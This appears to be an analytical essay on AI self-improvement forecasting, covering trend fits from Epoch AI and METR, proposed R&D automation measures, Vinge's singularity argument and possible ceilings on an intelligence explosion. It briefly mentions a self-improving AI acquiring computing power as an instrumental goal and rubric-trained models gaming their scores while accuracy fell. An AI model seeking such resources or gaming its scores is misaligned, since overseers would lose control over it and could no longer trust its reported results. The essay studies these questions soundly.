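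Todd later extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the reported shares, about 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, reaches 95% around the start of 2028. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches it in March 2027. Both curves fit the two points perfectly, but they reach 95% ten months apart. Neither curve shows whether the last 5% is the hardest part for AI.

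### A lasting bend or a single jump?

A one-time jump and a permanently steeper trend can look the same for months but lead to very different results later. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year. It could jump by 7 points and then return to its old slope, or its slope could double with no jump. After six months the index is up 14 points either way. After two years it is up 35 points in the first case and 56 in the second.

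Researchers have tried to tell these apart since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI first reported that its index had a single break, in April 2024, after which the best scores rose 90% faster. In April 2026 it tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted later scores, then added another observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly on their predictions for the next six months.

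For the three measures that had accelerated, a pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But on each measure, several other curves that bend upwards fit about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. As the table of exponents shows, curves that are nearly the same over six months can be enormously far apart after five years.

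The public index has since looked quite straight. Epoch AI estimates its slope at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The record score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which suggests no acceleration.

But if the break is placed two months later in the same data, at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the slopes are 12.8 before and 18.2 after, an acceleration of 42%. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of about three points either way, equal to two to three months of progress, so we can't tell from the public index whether a recent bend is real.

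Anthropic's index has had the same weakness. When Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, the company estimated that its progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it changed at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. Most of that difference came from one unusually high score.

Todd considered four explanations for Mythos at the time. It might have been a fluke, or it might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, which would keep the time horizon accelerating. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the feedback loop had begun. He thought the first two were the most plausible, and listed several things to watch over the next three months.

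His tests gave mixed results. One of the key ones was whether Mythos would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, as its score on Anthropic's index implied. Commentators later put it at about four hours, which counted against a large jump. He also wanted to see whether the next big releases would be above trend. On Anthropic's index, the later models, most of them unreleased, kept up the faster pace. METR then found that growth in training compute hadn't sped up, which makes his second explanation less likely.

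Mowshowitz makes the best case for a lasting bend. He accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a step up at Mythos, with the same trend before and after. That description no longer fitted once METR added the unreleased models. This is good evidence that Anthropic's faster pace lasted at least until October. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, and its index probably gives more weight to coding and long agent tasks than the public index does.

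### Measurements that would help

Ord proposes that companies report their generation times. Forecasters could then see when the rounds of self-improvement stop getting shorter, and should stop projecting hyperbolic growth at that point.

Release dates are a poor measure of generation time because companies can develop several models at once. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training within about four months, but the second may not have benefited from the first at all. To measure generation time, a company would have to record when a model started doing research and when a successor that benefited from that research was ready to take over.

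*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and its effects. Several would show whether people are still slowing the work. Companies could track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, which decisions they let AI make and which systems it can access without permission. They could also report how they divide computing power between uses, and how much of their research budget they spend on capital, such as chips, rather than on people.

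No single measure would be enough to show that AI was doing more of the research. Headcount might fall because a company ran short of money, and spending on chips might rise because chips became more expensive. But if there were fewer researchers, they spent less time on experiments, and models still improved faster, that would be hard to explain unless AI was doing more of the work. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, and to check how often human reviewers miss mistakes made by AI. More missed mistakes could mean that research was becoming less reliable as it sped up.

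Randomised experiments would be the best way to measure how much AI speeds people up, but they get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. A company could avoid losing participants who won't work without AI by randomly giving teams either its newest model or the previous one. The difference between the groups would show how much one generation adds, which is closer to the quantity used in the growth equation.

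Surveys are easier to run but provide much weaker evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and recommended larger samples and more early-warning indicators. It also noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can already estimate headcounts and the use of computing power from public sources. Companies could also publish the months in which each model finished training and began contributing to research. Outsiders could then see how old their data were, and competitors would learn very little about how to build the model.

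## What can be said about where self-improvement would end

Predicting where a process will end is different from predicting when it will get there. Someone who doesn't know a kettle's power can't say when it will boil, but can say that the water won't get much hotter than 100°C. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates how far AI could surpass people from how much time and how many resources that would take. Forethought's 2025 note on the transition to AI-driven research likewise distinguishes how high the final plateau would be from how fast progress would be on the way there.

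A kettle is easy to forecast because people already know the boiling point of water. The best-known argument about self-improving AI is that nobody can know in advance where it would end.

### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first met the problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the reply he got from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily invent a character who is stronger than he is, but he can't write down a much cleverer character's ideas without thinking of them himself.

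Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made this into an argument about the future. It has roughly four steps:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than people. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.
2. Those minds will drive progress much faster than people can, and will create still more intelligent minds.
3. They will differ from people as much as people differ from other animals.
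4. People therefore can't foresee the world those minds will make.

Vinge called this event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He meant a limit on what people can predict, which does not require any quantity to become infinite.

The first step treats intelligence as a single quantity. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that no person could, but people still chose most of the directions of AI research. If a system is ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, its behaviour should be harder to predict in some areas than in others.

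The argument depends mostly on the third step. Vinge's reason for it was that animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines will run such simulations faster still. This reason concerns speed, which Vinge himself thought was the less important difference. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". If it ran a million times faster, it could do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, but people could probably follow most of its conclusions, given enough time. A "strongly superhuman" mind would also think in ways that people can't. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years. The fourth step requires a strongly superhuman mind, and his main evidence that such a mind is possible was the analogy with animals.

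That analogy doesn't fully support him. In an email debate between Vinge and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, who do sometimes try to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches thrive around us. Insects understand nothing about human society, but they instinctively predict the few things about people that matter to them. People might likewise predict a few important things about much greater minds. But insects got their instincts over countless generations, as those that responded wrongly died, and people would have to get it right much sooner.

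In the same debate, Vinge concluded more mildly that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to little more than expecting big changes once superhumans exist. The milder claim is easier to defend, but it leaves room for partial forecasts.

In 1993 Vinge himself described a future in which the singularity never comes, because people can't automate the design work that better hardware needs. They would end up with very powerful computers and no way to improve them further. Five years later he rated a similar failure, in which people never learn to manage the complexity of software, as the second most likely outcome. So he thought people could describe a low endpoint quite well, even if not a high one.

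### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, accepted part of Vinge's argument. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished Vinge's view from the view that technology follows smooth and therefore predictable curves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he described a position between these two views.

Suppose an amateur watches Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a weaker grandmaster. She can't predict either player's next move, and in any given position she would guess the same move for both. But she can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that her friend will get them to the airport, even if she can't predict a single turn on the way.

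*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Imagine that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you estimate the probability of each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any one turn, you have exactly the same expectations about both programs' moves. Yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you gave a 1% chance, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

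This is a good reply to Vinge's fourth step, because it shows that people can predict the result of a greater mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves. But the passenger has to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* added that a thermostat allows the same kind of prediction. It will keep a room at 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. So the prediction depends on a known target and a proven ability to reach it, whether or not any intelligence is involved.

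Without a known target, much less can be predicted. If the passenger doesn't know where her friend is going, she can predict only that he will stay on the roads and stop for fuel. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, one can guess that a self-improving AI would acquire more computing power, since that helps with nearly any goal. This guess is useful, but it reveals little about how capable the AI would eventually be, or at what.

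When the tasks are unknown, a company would have to choose the scores that its self-improvement loop tries to raise, whereas the rules of chess settle what counts as a win. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reason to expect those scores to get very high, but not to expect abilities that nobody scored to rise with them. For example, models trained on rubrics have scored higher on them while their answers got less accurate.

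The AI systems in the loop would have the same difficulty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves, since otherwise they could play as well as it does. Similarly, an AI that builds a better successor may have good reasons to think the successor will do well, but it can't work out everything the successor will do. Asking the current AI where the process will end therefore doesn't get around Vinge's argument.

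Chess also differs from self-improvement in a more basic way. The amateur predicts how one game will end, which is much easier than predicting how good Kasparov will be in ten years. For that she would have to know how much room he has left to improve. In noughts and crosses, a careful player has no room to improve, because even a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Predicting where self-improvement would end means finding similar limits for much harder tasks.

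### Six possible ceilings

Ord's Forethought paper lists six limits that could stop an intelligence explosion. They differ a lot in how much anyone knows about their height.

The highest limit is that of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some things, could lose a game if it started at a large enough disadvantage, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. For example, if the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however clever the forecaster. Limits like this certainly exist for particular tasks, but nobody has quantified the limit for intelligence in general.

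Resources set a lower limit, which physics makes easier to estimate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, calculated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, so AI could use roughly 300,000 times as much energy as it did then. Capturing all the sun's output would multiply that by another billion. Beyond the solar system, growth would be slow, because a civilisation spreading outwards at a fixed speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time gives it only eight times the space.

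The hardware limit is how much computation can be done per unit of energy. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as efficient. Landauer's limit, which is further off, is the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. It allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If a simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about three million times the 10¹³ or so possible in early 2025. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

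Much less is known about the limit of the algorithmic paradigm. Even the best possible neural network might use computing power far less efficiently than some other design. The theorems about transformers don't settle this, because they don't show how efficiently a network can learn.

Training data could be a different kind of limit, since it may stop some abilities from improving but not others. During a short burst of self-improvement, an AI can't always pick up the unwritten knowledge that a job requires.

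Finally, self-improvement might stall early because of a flaw in the AI that starts it. For example, a system that can't recognise its own bad research might fill its successors with false results. Ord also suggests that a system could grow so large and complicated that it becomes hard to improve, which is similar to the failure Vinge described. This ceiling could be anywhere above the present level.

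Self-improvement stops at the first limit it reaches, so the best-understood limits give only an upper bound. Physics allows far more computing, but that is no evidence that self-improvement would get far enough to use it. Ord warns that people often assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then describe the resulting AI as perfectly rational or all-knowing. It might stop far below that, and the stop might be temporary if somebody finds a better kind of chip or algorithm that raises the limit.

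### How far software could improve

The most important number for a software loop is how much more efficient AI software can become. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude (ten trillion times), with a range of 9 to 17 orders.

They estimated that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. They assumed that GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take 10²⁹ operations to train, because they expected it to be as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-2. If an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation, a difference of five orders of magnitude.

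They then ask how far software could surpass the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and the brain evolved without foresight and under biological constraints. Davidson estimates that improving on these limits could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17.

The first part now looks too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, at most 100 times the figure for a human lifetime. Starting from those models, the gap to the brain is about two orders of magnitude, and the whole range falls to between 6 and 14. The comparison is rough because these models are much better than people at some things and worse at others, so no single figure can express how useful one of their operations is.

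The second part is mostly informed guesswork. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says he interviewed people about how software might surpass the brain, asked how large they thought each gain could be, and had others review the results. One component covers improvements nobody had thought of, which he calls "especially ungrounded". When a critic ran simulations with a range of values for this limit, Davidson replied that the real uncertainty was much larger than the simulations allowed for.

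The range seems narrower when measured in years of progress. If efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, 9 orders of magnitude of improvement would take about 12 years and 17 would take about 22. The highest estimate is 100 million times the lowest, but steady growth would cover that difference in a decade, and a self-improvement loop ten times as fast would cover it in a year.

None of this shows how capable AI would be at the endpoint, because nobody knows what a system with ten trillion times as much effective computing power could do. The answer could be quite different for mathematics and for running a shop. Davidson and colleagues also left out regulation and other human constraints, and they note that progress could slow long before reaching a physical limit.

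### Why the curve doesn't reveal its ceiling

Forecasters might hope to find the plateau by watching for the curve to bend. The usual model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth slows as A approaches K and stops when A reaches it. The table compares two processes that start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling a thousand times as high as the other's.

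| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 |

After five years the two differ by 3%, which no existing measure of AI could detect. In a logistic process, the percentage growth rate has fallen by 10% when A reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and only a little over three doublings then remain. A 10% fall would be very hard to see in AI data, since even the apparent 42% acceleration on Epoch AI's index depends on where one places the break in the trend.

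A self-improvement loop could give even less warning. Ord models a ceiling on super-exponential growth by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels the growth:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

As an extreme example, let f(A) be A² per year and K be a million, so that A starts at 1 and levels off at 1,000. A takes almost a year to reach 100, and by then the ceiling has slowed its growth by only 1%. It then goes from 100 to 900 in less than four days. Real loops would be slower, if only because each generation takes some minimum time, but the example shows that a ceiling can have almost no visible effect until shortly before growth levels off.

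The first slowdown might also occur because the generation time has reached its minimum, not because of a ceiling. The growth rate would then stop rising, and an observer who took that for the end of the process would predict a plateau much too low.

Forecasters can locate a plateau early only if they know what will cause it. For example, they couldn't work out water's boiling point just from kettle readings of 40°C and 60°C. They know the cause for Landauer's limit and for benchmarks with a maximum score, but not for research ability.

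### When a measure goes to infinity and ability doesn't

An AI's reliability can only approach 100%, even if the time between its failures grows without limit. If a system improves from one failure in 100 tasks to one in a million, the number of tasks per failure grows 10,000-fold, but reliability rises only from 99% to 99.9999%.

Ord compares an infinite time between failures to the singularity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates and would vanish in others, unlike the one at the centre. An infinite time between failures likewise disappears when reliability is measured as a percentage. Ord also doubts that the time between failures could drive an explosion, because it measures how long a system can keep going, which needn't make the next generation arrive any sooner.

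Effective computing power is a more serious case, because the software loop would increase it. With an unlimited amount, a system could search through every possible game of chess and play perfectly, but Ord notes that its performance might level off on work that nobody can reliably score.

So self-improvement could go very far without making every ability equally strong. The final system might have reached the limit of what is possible in mathematics and still be mediocre at work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on results that take a long time to arrive. This isn't inevitable, because a system with enormous computing power might invent better ways to learn from a few real outcomes.

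### The order of arrival

Toner thinks that forecasters pay too much attention to where AI is going and too little to the order in which abilities arrive. That order affects who gains power, who loses out and who can manage the consequences, and those people then influence what developers build next. Ten abilities can arrive in about 3.6 million orders, and while most of the differences would hardly matter, some would. Toner wants people to push ahead now with AI for safety research and for defence against biological and cyber attacks, so that these uses don't lag behind.

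As an example of the opposite view, Toner shows a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. She also quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who distrusts following a trend to its end and assuming the route there doesn't matter much.

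There is a reasonable case for that habit. If AI soon repairs its own weaknesses, a weakness that lasts a few weeks matters less than the abilities AI will have afterwards. The faster AI improves itself, the less time anyone has to benefit from one ability arriving before another. On this view, AI ends up with the same abilities however fast it improves, just as the kettle ends up at the same temperature however quickly it heats.

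Whether that is right depends partly on which ceiling stops the process. The laws of physics are the same for every developer, so if self-improvement continues until it reaches the limits they set, different routes should lead to similar results. The other ceilings depend on history, so two companies that start with different designs and data could stop improving at different levels of ability, with different weaknesses. The order in which their systems gained abilities would then help determine the endpoint.

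Even if every route leads to the same place, the route can matter because something may go wrong along the way. If AI makes it easy to design a dangerous virus a year before it makes it easy to stop one, people could catch the virus during that year, even though both abilities would eventually have arrived. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity but that people could choose its starting conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and admitted that it may not be clear which push is right.
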